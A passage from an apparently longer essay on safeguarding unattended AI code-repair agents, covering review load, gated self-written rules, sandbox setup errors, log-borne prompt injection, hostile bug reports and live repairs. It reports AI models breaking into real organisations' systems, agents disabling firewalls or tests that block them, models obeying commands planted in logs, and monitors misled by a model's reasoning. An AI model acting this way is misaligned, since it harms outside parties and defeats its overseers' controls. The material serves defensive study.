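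Grouping fixes reduces the number of pull requests but not the amount of code to review. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) describes a feature that takes up to 25 code-quality findings and returns a single pull request. At 25 per group, 2,000 fixes would make 80 pull requests, but reading them at five minutes a fix would still take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A bad fix is also harder to reverse in a group, because someone must either revert the other 24 with it or remove it by hand. A repair agent should therefore fix only one fault in each pull request.

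He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where reviewers did fall behind. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The raw average per active developer rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Review changed as follows:

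| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who acted as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages and totals have the same starting period, about nine times as many pull requests received no human review (32% of 3.1 times the starting total, compared with 11% of the starting total).

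The measured quality of the code didn't fall, which is the best argument against a strict gate. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undetected defects, outages, and code that is hard to maintain. The review figures are also company-wide trends with no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the decline in review AI caused. Most importantly for self-repair, this company's developers were using the tools themselves and had probably seen much of the code before they submitted it, whereas the reviewer of an unattended agent's patch is the first person to see it.

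Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written code. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request and 19.4% would block a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and records from public projects look less strict. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, humans without AI reviewers handled 8% of the reviewed agent-written ones and 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. These figures probably understate human oversight, because some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

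Automated reviewers can help, but they don't seem to be an equal replacement for human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that humans suggested. Part of the gap may be due to developers ignoring good advice from the AI reviewers.

It makes sense to limit the agent's output to what reviewers have time to check. If a developer can spend half an hour each morning on repairs, and a careful review takes ten minutes, the agent should have at most three pull requests open. It can write reports about further faults until the queue shrinks. An unreviewed pull request should stay unmerged, however long it waits.

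Patches should also be small and have a named owner. In another team's experiment, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling the code as AI-written had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of AI-written code, about twice the share for human-written code.

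### Repairs to the agent itself

Changes that the agent makes to its own instructions or tools carry over into later repairs, and resetting the sandbox doesn't remove them if the company stores the instructions elsewhere. Oliveira mentions that Agentic Autofix writes "memories", which he expects to help prevent new vulnerabilities. They may well do so, but an incorrect memory could spread its mistake just as widely.

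Suppose that, after the crash at record 4,001, the agent writes itself a rule: "If a record causes an error, skip it and continue." The rule fixes that night's fault. A month later the texting service is down, so every record causes an error. The agent follows its rule when it repairs the job, and the job then skips all 12,000 customers and ends normally.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate for rules of this kind. Their harness leaves the model unchanged. When an agent's scores stall or drop during a task, the harness posts a notice, and the agent can respond by writing a rule in plain language. The rule is provisional, which means that it applies while the harness tests it but becomes permanent only if it passes. The main test is a replay:

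1. The harness picks up to three recorded sessions with the failure that the rule should fix. It also picks up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions in which the agent did well on at least one measure.
2. It runs these sessions again with the new rule and scores them from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools.
3. If any score in any session falls by 0.05 or more, it rejects the rule, however much the rule helped elsewhere.
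4. Otherwise, it accepts the rule if the score that the rule should improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions.

For example, the harness would reject a rule that raised task completion from 0.40 to 0.70 in the failed session but lowered correct tool use from 0.90 to 0.80 in a protected one.

When a replay isn't possible, the harness uses a weaker test. It checks the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. If there are no earlier sessions to compare with, the harness sets the earlier failure rate at 100%, so one good session out of three is enough. If the failure really happens half the time, a useless rule would pass with 87.5% probability (1 − 0.5³). This test also includes no protected cases. In the four experimental runs where replay was impossible, the harness rejected none of the 70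 proposed rules.

The experiments covered four models and three benchmarks in 16 pairs of runs, one run in each pair with the harness and one without. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness accepted 1,244. Replay accepted 420 rules and rejected 383, of which 211 (55%) had fixed the original failure but made something else worse. So about a third of the 631 rules that fixed their original failure in replay also caused a measurable regression, and a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted them.

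The true share of harmful rules could be higher, because each replay included at most two protected cases. It could also be lower, because models vary from run to run and the researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same result. Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The experiments show that agents often propose harmful rules, but not how much the gate itself improves their work, because no run accepted every rule immediately. The harness also raised total spending by 72%, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

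Rules that pass testing individually can still do harm together. In one pair of runs, the agent with the harness started 0.017 points ahead of the agent without it and ended 0.016 behind, while its number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much to read. The harness retests the whole set of rules against its recorded cases, but it detects only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, and this decline was smaller and spread over many tasks.

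A company that lets its repair agent learn should therefore limit the number of active rules and give each one an expiry date. Provisional rules should apply only in the sandbox. A permanent rule should go through its own pull request, separate from any patch, so that a reviewer who is busy with the reminder job doesn't approve the rule without examining it.

### Why the agent must not edit its own fence

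Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent can't edit the program that scores it, the gate, the recorded cases, or the record of accepted rules. A repair agent needs the same restriction because it treats obstacles as faults to repair. It can remove a connection error by opening the sandbox's firewall, or unblock a release by deleting the test that blocks it. The gate can't catch such a change because the check is run by the altered gate.

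The damage also lasts much longer than that of an ordinary breach. Suppose, as before, that the agent breaks its limits on one night in 1,000. If each breach ends with the session, the company can expect about 0.4 unprotected nights a year. If a breach removes the fence for good and nobody notices, every later night is unprotected too, and the expected number rises to about 59.

The restriction should cover the sandbox's definition, the firewall's list of addresses, the tests and their settings, the build and deployment instructions, the monitoring thresholds, and the agent's permanent instructions. These are best kept in a separate repository that the agent has no credentials for. If some of them have to stay beside the code, the program that collects the patch should reject any patch that changes them. It has to do this before it opens the pull request, because opening one may immediately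 run the build instructions.

Sometimes the sandbox's restrictions cause the failure, for instance when the internal package mirror has moved and the firewall still allows only the old address. The agent can then put the new address in its report, and a person can update the firewall's list of allowed addresses in the morning.

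## When the sandbox does not hold

A sandbox can fail in three ways: somebody sets it up wrongly, hostile text misleads the agent inside it, or the agent gets out. The two bans still offer some protection in each case, but what they protect varies.

### A sandbox that nobody had closed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner company whose test environment Anthropic was using. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them. Four of the six involved the same organization, where the model got into a database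 with several hundred rows of production data. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the disclosure hadn't noticed the break-ins.

That count was too low because Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. The total is now seven runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. The models often wrote that they believed this, but when researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model, Mythos 5, behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous.

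Like the AISI figures, these numbers can't show how often a repair agent would do such things, because the models were given hacking tasks and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The setup mistake is more relevant to repair, because anyone can make it. Two companies worked on the same sandbox, and neither discovered that it was online. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment itself.

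The test machines had no access to Anthropic's own sensitive systems or customer data, which amounts to the first ban. That protected Anthropic but not the three organizations. Similarly, if a booking service's sandbox is online but contains only invented customers and no live keys, the agent can't text the 12,000 real customers or delete their bookings, but it can still bother or attack anyone else on the internet. If somebody instead leaves a production key in a sandbox with no network, the key is useless until somebody opens a connection.

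Each ban can therefore make up for a mistake in the other, as long as a single mistake can't break both. Building the sandbox by copying a production machine risks breaking both, because the copy may include the keys and the permission to connect.

The wording of the prompt can make a setup mistake worse. People often tell a repair agent that everything around it is a test copy. If that is wrong, the agent has a reason to treat real customers as fictional. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions of the environment.

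### Text that an attacker puts in the log

An attacker can put text in front of a repair agent without access to the company's systems. When a program fails on something a user typed, it usually copies the input into the error message. Anyone who can fill in the booking form can therefore try to get a sentence into the log, and anyone who can file a bug report can reach the agent even more easily.

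*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested whether models would obey commands planted in logs and similar records. Eight models each investigated 32 of these records five times, using software that intercepted the commands before they could run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command. Llama 3.3 70B issued them in 86.2% of trials, and the other six models in 8.8% to 53.8%. Even Sonnet was probably affected, since it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of its 160 trials but in none of 50 trials with harmless logs.

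When Shah told the models to investigate without carrying out any fixes, every model obeyed the planted text in less than 2% of trials except Llama, which still obeyed in 30%. That instruction suits an agent that only diagnoses faults, but a repair agent has to try its fixes. Among commercial filters, Google's caught none of the 32 planted texts and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognized the same texts outside a log.

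Having another model summarize the log first may not make it safer either. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), GPT-4o mini was much easier to mislead when it summarized security logs than when it classified them or recommended a response. It is safer to export only a description of anything a user typed, such as "name: 212 characters, two line breaks", as with the fields of a failing record.

When an agent in a closed sandbox obeys a planted command, the immediate damage is small. It may delete the fake customer records or send each customer a hundred texts, which the sandbox traps instead of delivering. It can't send the source code to the attacker, because the sandbox blocks outside communication, the third part of the lethal trifecta.

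### A harmful patch needs no way out

An attacker can do harm through the patch itself, because the patch is meant to leave the sandbox. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced five hostile versions of each of 150 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Each version kept the original repair request and added a request for a change that would create a security flaw. Averaged over three models, 51.7% of the hostile reports led to a patch that passed the project's tests and contained the flaw. The agents fixed the original bugs about as often as before, so the attacks could not be detected from the success rate.

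This figure covers only attacks that had already worked once, because Trad and colleagues kept a hostile report only after it had led a separate agent to insert the flaw. A real attacker could test reports in the same way before using them, though. The three models (GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R) are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Automatic checks missed many of these patches. Semgrep, the better of two code scanners, flagged between 32% and 40% of the flawed patches that had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the bug report, the patch and the scanners' findings, was the most accurate detector, classifying 75.8% of cases correctly.

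In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), 46 of 51 hostile bug reports (90.2%) achieved their purpose against another repair agent. In 13 of the 46, that purpose was only to waste computing time or reviewers' time. In ten others, the patch could leak secrets or run an attacker's code in a poorly isolated test environment, so it could do harm before anybody merged it. The second sandbox, which tests each patch, therefore needs to be free of secrets too.

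Such an attack can succeed even if the agent never breaks either ban. The agent writes the harmful lines in a sealed sandbox, a reviewer approves them, and production later runs them with production's keys. The reviewer has the best chance of stopping this by asking what each line has to do with the fault. A fix that skips records without a phone number takes about two lines. If the patch also reads a new setting or starts another program, somebody other than the agent should explain why. Showing the reviewer the error text the agent worked from also helps, since a strange request may be easier to spot there than in the code.

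### An agent that gets out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*, 2026).

Escapes of this kind seem to be rarer than setup mistakes. Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find that models had used various setup mistakes, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. This is one company's report about itself, and one of its searches had already missed an incident. Still, it suggests that most operators should check their settings before worrying about flaws in their virtual machines.

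An agent that escapes the sandbox is no longer held by the sandbox's barriers, but it still lacks any credential that was never within its reach. The access it gains depends on the computer that hosts the sandbox. A developer's laptop may contain saved logins for production, the texting service and email, so an escape there could let the agent both change production and send messages. A separate machine used only for the sandbox would give it much less access. A second network block, on equipment outside that machine, can also keep blocking outbound messages after the sandbox fails.

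A lack of credentials may only slow down an agent that can escape the sandbox, since it may be able to break into another system without them. It could also change the tests or the program that collects patches, if these run on the same machine. Any patch from a session with a suspected escape should be discarded, even if it looks correct.

The operator can also avoid giving the agent a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic tells its testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. This is another reason to accept "not fixed" as a result from a repair agent.

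### Leaks through side effects

Even a sandbox with no mistakes and no known flaws can't guarantee complete secrecy. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the person who called it. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage, such as a file that another program can read later.
- Legitimate channels, meaning outputs that have to leave. His example is the bill for the program's services, which could carry a few bits of hidden information.
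- Covert channels, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program affects how busy the computer is, and another program on the same computer can observe that.

Total isolation would close every channel, but a totally isolated program couldn't call any other program, including the operating system, and Lampson considered that quite impractical. Otherwise somebody has to list and block every channel, and he doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. As an easier alternative for people who can accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but closing covert channels seems to slow the system down unreasonably.

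For a repair agent, the patch is a far more important leak channel than the load on the computer. Like Lampson's bill, the patch is a legitimate channel, but it can carry much more data. Two lines of 80 characters have room for 16 ten-digit phone numbers. The most reliable protection is to keep anything worth leaking out of the sandbox, because this works even against channels that nobody has thought of. Invented customer records keep real personal data out, but the source code has to be there. A company that considers its code highly confidential can run the sandbox on hardware it shares with nobody, so that no outsider's program can observe the load.

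Lampson also noted that a program that works badly leaves evidence in the form of wrong results, while a leak usually leaves none.

### What 300 clean sessions can show

Suppose the repair agent has completed 300 sessions and nobody has detected a leak. If each session leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 300 clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

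*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A record of 300 sessions without a leak is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 1%, or about 100 leaks in 10,000 sessions. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 sessions are too few to show that. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions without a leak.

| Clean sessions in a row | Highest leak rate at 95% confidence | Leaks in 10,000 sessions at that rate | Time needed at three sessions a night |
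|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 10 nights |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 100 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 27 years |

The same reasoning applies to Sonnet's perfect score in the log experiment. Shah reports that 0 planted commands in 160 trials is compatible with a rate of up to 2.3%. (That interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its limit is slightly higher than the 1.9% that the formula above gives.)

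These limits hold only if somebody would have noticed every leak. If the monitoring detects only half of them, the limit after 300 clean sessions doubles to about 2%. Future sessions must also resemble past ones. An attacker can choose what to write in a log and when, so 300 sessions with ordinary logs are weak evidence of how the agent will treat a hostile log.

Counting clean sessions is also a poor way to find setup mistakes. A random sample of 300 runs from the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed would have had about a 99% chance of missing all six with a break-in. Trying to open an outside connection from the affected machines would have exposed the fault at once. It makes sense to test barriers directly and to use statistics only for things that depend on the agent's choices, such as how often it follows hostile text.

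### What the operator needs

The operator needs logs that the agent can't change, stored outside the sandbox and preferably on another machine. They should record every command, every attempted connection, the evidence the agent received and the patch it produced. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, by which time a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of it. The operator should also keep a list of all sandboxes and sessions, so that a search doesn't miss any transcripts.

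An alarm should go off when the agent attempts something forbidden, even if the sandbox blocks the attempt. A blocked connection to the production database may come from a forgotten setting in the reminder job, or it may be the first sign of hostile text in the log. The alarm should depend on what the agent does, regardless of the reasons it gives. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

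Since nobody may be awake to see the alarm, it should also stop the agent automatically. Anthropic now uses a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A program outside the repair sandbox should cut the sandbox's network access, revoke its credentials, hold back any patch, and freeze the virtual machine so that a person can examine it and decide whether to restart. A time limit also helps. The runs in the Anthropic incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, much longer than a repair to the reminder job should take. But a stop triggered after the fact would have been too slow to prevent the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so it can't replace the barriers.

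Finally, the operator has to repeat the checks after each change, including changes outside the sandbox, such as a new firewall rule at the hosting company or a new version of the model. Anthropic now wants testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation, and the operator of a repair sandbox can do the same by running an automatic connection test before each session. If the test reaches anything forbidden, the agent shouldn't start. After a change of model, the count of clean sessions starts again from zero, because the 300 clean sessions were run with a model the company no longer uses.

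## Which repairs may be made on a live system

A service stays broken while an agent tests a fix in a sandbox and a person reads the patch. A booking website, for example, loses money every minute it can't take bookings. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a guide for companies that run agents, warns that recovery by hand alone "scales poorly and can turn routine degradations into incidents". Speed also matters for security. In TechRadar's opinion piece *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a co-founder of the security company Mondoo points out that fixing a flaw within minutes, rather than leaving it open for a week, barely gives attackers a chance to use it. He still wants a person to authorize any change to a production database.

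Some faults also exist only in the running program. A process may hold a damaged value in memory, or two parts of it may each be waiting for the other to finish, and a fresh copy in a sandbox has neither problem. A restart may clear the fault, but it also loses whatever the process was doing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*, give the example of vLLM, a program that serves language models to many users. In older versions, a single request with a specially made image could crash the server and drop everybody else's requests.

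Both objections are sound. Waiting has a price, and sometimes it is higher than the price of a bad repair.

### Weighing the wait against the damage

A simple test compares the two. Act on the live system if

cost of waiting > chance of damage × size of the damage

Suppose it takes 45 minutes to wake an engineer, test the fix in a sandbox and review it, and the outage costs $200 a minute. Waiting then costs 45 × $200 = $9,000.

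| Chance of damage | Size of the damage | Expected damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Wait |
| 2% | $5,000 | $100 | Act |

The chance of damage is the same in both rows, so the decision depends only on how large the worst loss could be. With $1,000,000 at stake, acting makes sense only if the chance of damage is below 0.9% ($9,000 ÷ $1,000,000). By the rule of thumb for clean sessions, a company would need about 330 live repairs in a row without damage to show that the chance is that low, and each repair would risk the $1,000,000 loss.

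The test also overstates the benefit of live repair because it assumes that the repair works. If the agent's fix ends the outage only 30% of the time, an attempt saves an average of 0.3 × $9,000 = $2,700, which is still far more than $100. But a 2% chance of $200,000 damage means an expected loss of $4,000. In that case, a company should allow a repair that is sure to work but refuse one that works 30% of the time.

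The reminder job clearly fails the test. Suppose ten customers miss early bookings because their reminders came late, and each missed booking costs $40. Waiting until morning would then cost $400, which is little compared with the harm a bad repair could do to the 12,000 people on the list.

### When nobody can put a limit on the damage

The test needs a dollar figure for the damage, and for some actions nobody can supply one. If a live repair exposes the customer list, strangers can copy it repeatedly, and the company may never learn who has it. With a 2% chance of damage and a $9,000 cost of waiting, the decision changes from repairing to waiting when the damage reaches $450,000. A leak of 12,000 names, numbers and booking times could cost much less than that or much more. An operator who wants to make the repair can justify it by picking a low estimate.

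Much of the loss also falls on people who have no say in the decision. The company saves the $9,000, but the leak could lead a burglar to a customer's empty house.

Disclosures and other irreversible actions (class R4 in the earlier scheme) therefore shouldn't go through the test at all. For the rest, the action itself has to limit the damage. Somebody can work out in advance the worst case for a command that can only restart one web server, but not for an agent with a production login, because even an agent with a sensible plan may change it.

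### Three actions that need no new code

Three live actions meet this standard most often: restarting a process, switching off a feature, and returning to the previous version. All three are fixed commands that people can write and rehearse before anything breaks. They can also end an outage before anyone finds its cause.

The repair agent doesn't need access to production for any of these repairs. An ordinary program on the production side can hold the credential and run the command when a predefined condition is met. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends this for bad releases, with automatic rollback when a test fails or a change doesn't have the desired effect. If the company also wants the agent's judgment, the agent can write "restart web server 3" in its output file. The production-side program then checks that the request is on its list and that it hasn't restarted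 that server in the past hour. The agent never chooses the wording of a command, so hostile text in a log can at worst cause an unnecessary restart.

### Restarting a process

A restart suits a program that is in a bad state and can resume its work without repeating any of it. Before the restart, a program in production can save a copy of the process's memory, which may hold the only evidence of the fault. The copy may also contain keys and customers' details, so it has to stay out of the sandbox.

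The reminder job doesn't qualify, because it starts again from the first customer. Restarts can also overload a shared system when too many happen at once, as Amazon's repairs did in 2011 and Google's restarts did in June 2025.

Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks requests to its cloud services against policies such as usage limits. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report that the new code lacked proper error handling and had no switch to turn it off. Google released the code region by region, but this did not reveal the fault, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June somebody made such a change with blank fields, and Service Control began crashing around the world.

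Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted on a status page, says engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had an emergency bypass ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. The smaller regions then recovered. In the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all depended on. BTW Media's *One policy every region* says the largest region remained impaired for up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. During that time, Google limited new restarts and moved some of the load to other databases.

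A tool that restarts processes automatically should limit restarts across the whole system as well as for each process. It should restart one server, check that the server is healthy, and only then restart the next.

### Switching off a feature

A feature switch lets an operator turn off one part of a program without releasing new code. If the booking website crashes whenever it tries to show a map, the company can switch off the map and keep taking bookings. A program can also turn off a failing part by itself. AWS's guide for agents suggests an automatic cutoff that stops calling an outside service when, for example, half the requests in a minute fail, and tries again every 30 seconds. The guide also recommends telling users that the service is degraded, so that they don't mistake a worse result for a normal one.

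But a switch is code too, and it may contain a bug that nobody finds until an emergency. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, describes such a case (Cloudflare, 2025). It was enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer. Engineers followed the standard procedure and turned the tool off with a "killswitch" that had worked in earlier incidents.

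Nobody had ever used that switch on a rule of this type. The program skipped the rule correctly, but then looked for the rule's result, found none, and returned an error to the visitor. The bug had been there for years. Because the switch took effect worldwide within seconds, the errors affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, and they lasted roughly 25 minutes.

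The reliability engineer who writes the blog Surfing Complexity remains "a huge fan of killswitches" after this incident, because systems will always do something unexpected and operators need ways to change them while they run. That seems right, but Cloudflare's experience is a reason to test each killswitch in advance on every kind of feature it is supposed to control, and to turn a feature off for a few users before turning it off for everyone.

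### Returning to the previous version

Cloudflare ended the outage by reversing the change, and all traffic was back to normal about a minute after engineers started the reversal. But they started it 21 minutes after declaring an incident in response to automated alerts, so an automatic reversal triggered by the jump in errors might have spared customers most of the outage.

Reversal works well when a change leaves nothing behind. AWS describes running two identical copies of a service. The operator installs the new version on the idle copy and directs users to it, then can go back by directing them to the old copy again. AWS lists "zero data loss" among the advantages, but only for stateless services, which store no data of their own.

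An automatic rollback can fail if the repair changed the database. Suppose a new version of the booking service splits each phone number into a country code and a local number, and deletes the old column. An hour later the website starts failing, and an automatic rollback restores the previous version. That version needs the deleted column, so it fails for every customer. Restoring the database as well would bring the column back but erase an hour of bookings.

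Old code may fail on new data even if the columns haven't changed. Restoring last month's sign-up form, which required a phone number, would prevent more empty fields, but the reminder job would still crash on record 4,001.

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes a way to keep the road back open by splitting a change into two releases. In its example, a group of servers has to switch from storing data in one format, XML, to another, JSON:

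1. **Prepare.** The first release teaches every server to read both formats, but they all continue to write XML.
2. **Activate.** The second release, which goes out only when every server has the first, makes them write JSON.

If the second release fails, the servers go back to the first, which can read everything written in the meantime. If they went back to the version before the first release, they couldn't read the JSON files. The method also works for changes that involve no stored data. For example, if servers signal every five seconds that they are alive and the interval is to become ten seconds, the first release makes all of them tolerate a ten-second gap, and the second changes the interval.

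Somebody should therefore decide before each release whether the company can safely reverse it, and record the answer where the rollback program will read it. If the answer is no, the program should leave the release in place and call a person.

### Repairing a program while it is paused

None of the three actions saves the work in a crashing process. Tan and colleagues study a more ambitious repair that does, which they call runtime healing. When the program hits an error, their framework pauses it. An agent reads the source code, inspects the values in memory and writes a few lines of Python, which run inside the paused program and change those values so that the program can continue. The source code doesn't change, so the same fault can recur.

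To measure how well this works, they built HealBench, a set of 265 runtime errors from 18 real software projects. Each error comes from a bug with a known fix, and a repair succeeds if the program continues and passes a test that the fixed version also passes. The set leaves out errors from which a program can't continue, such as running out of memory. Each of four agent systems tried to repair every error once with each of three models.

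The best combination was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6-Terra. It got the program through the interrupted operation in 38.11% of cases (101 programs) and passed the test in 28.68% (76 programs). The other 25 of those 101 programs carried on with something wrong, which on a live system can be worse than a crash, because a crash at least makes the problem visible. The weakest combination passed the test in 4.91% of cases.

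Sometimes the correct repair is to let the program fail. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that expects a pair of numbers and receives only one. A bad repair returns the single number and skips the check, while a good one reports the invalid input.

Resuming a program also creates risks because it continues after the failed statement instead of retrying it. If that statement is a loop, the program may skip the rest of the loop. The reminder job could skip the remaining 7,999 customers and end normally. If a repair fails halfway, its changes to memory and any effects outside the program can remain.

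A repair that passes the test can still do something nobody wanted. The web browser qutebrowser crashed while reading a damaged cache file of ad-blocking data. The developers' fix reports the error. Fixes from two of the agent systems also deleted the file, but they passed because the test checked only the error message. In another case, an agent could get past an error in Pillow, an image library, by allowing incomplete images, but that setting also turns off some later checks for damaged files. A third repair printed the contents of users' cookies, which can let someone take over a login session.

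### HealGuard and its false alarms

Tan and colleagues designed HealGuard to catch such side effects. It works in three stages:

1. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting a file, and the input that determines what each one does, such as the file's path. They can also list the condition that decides whether a security check runs.
2. The agent has to write its repair in HealCore, a reduced form of Python without the features that make code hard to analyze. HealGuard rejects anything else before it runs.
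3. HealGuard marks every value that the repair has changed and traces where those values could go. If one can reach a protected input, HealGuard rejects the repair and lets the original crash happen. If the analysis is inconclusive, the program continues, but a check in front of each protected operation blocks it unless the input is clearly independent of the repair.

Across all 12 combinations, 545 runs passed their test, and HealGuard flagged 95 of them (17.4%). Tan and colleagues have no independent safety labels for the flagged runs, so some are probably harmless.

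They measured accuracy separately, on 684 constructed cases, half of them unsafe. HealGuard caught all 342 unsafe cases, but it also flagged 234 of the 342 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 68.42%. How often an alarm would be right in practice depends on how common unsafe repairs are. Suppose they make up 5% of 1,000 repairs:

- All 50 unsafe repairs trigger an alarm.
- Of the 950 safe repairs, about 650 also trigger one (950 × 0.6842).
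- So 50 of about 700 alarms are right, or about 7%.

The constructed cases may make HealGuard look worse than it is. People also labeled 265 recorded runs by one of the agent systems and judged 17 unsafe. HealGuard flagged all 17 and 49 of the other 248, so about 26% of its alarms were right. But with only 17 unsafe runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 16%, by the same formula as for clean sessions. All these results come from analyzing recorded or simulated runs, so they don't show that HealGuard would have stopped an operation in time.

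False alarms matter less for HealGuard than for most security tools because when it rejects a repair, the program crashes as it would have without one. But the rejection doesn't undo changes the repair has already made in memory, so it is safest to end the process at that point instead of letting it handle the error and continue.

For the reminder job, HealGuard is designed to catch a made-up phone number before it reaches the texting service, provided someone has listed that request as protected. It tracks values, but generally not the decisions that depend on them. If a repair clears the mark that shows who has been texted, the job sends a second text to an unaltered number. Under HealGuard's policy, that is a violation only if the developers have also listed the check of that mark. Tan and colleagues advise against using such healing in production without declared protections and stronger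 isolation.

### Acting first and undoing it if things get worse

HealGuard and ARGUS, the gate described earlier, are designed to stop a harmful action before it happens. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead lets an agent act on a live cloud service and reverses the changes if the service gets worse.

STRATUS measures how bad things are with a single number:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

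The weights *w* are positive numbers that reflect how much each problem matters, and a complete outage counts as infinite. Two agents that can only read the system detect and diagnose the fault. A third then tries to repair it:

1. It locks the system, so that no other agent can make changes, and records the current state.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the number is no higher than before, the changes stay.
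4. If the number has risen, a fourth agent reverses the commands one by one, starting with the last.

In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while the agent takes a machine out of service, and ends at 9, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, the severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between such attempts never exceeds its starting level if the undo always restores the recorded state exactly. To make exact restoration likely, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For instance, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

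Running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, compared with 46.2% for the next best agent. On a second set, ITBench, it solved half of 18 problems, and that set's own agent solved 9.2%. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on the 13 AIOpsLab problems:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
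|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
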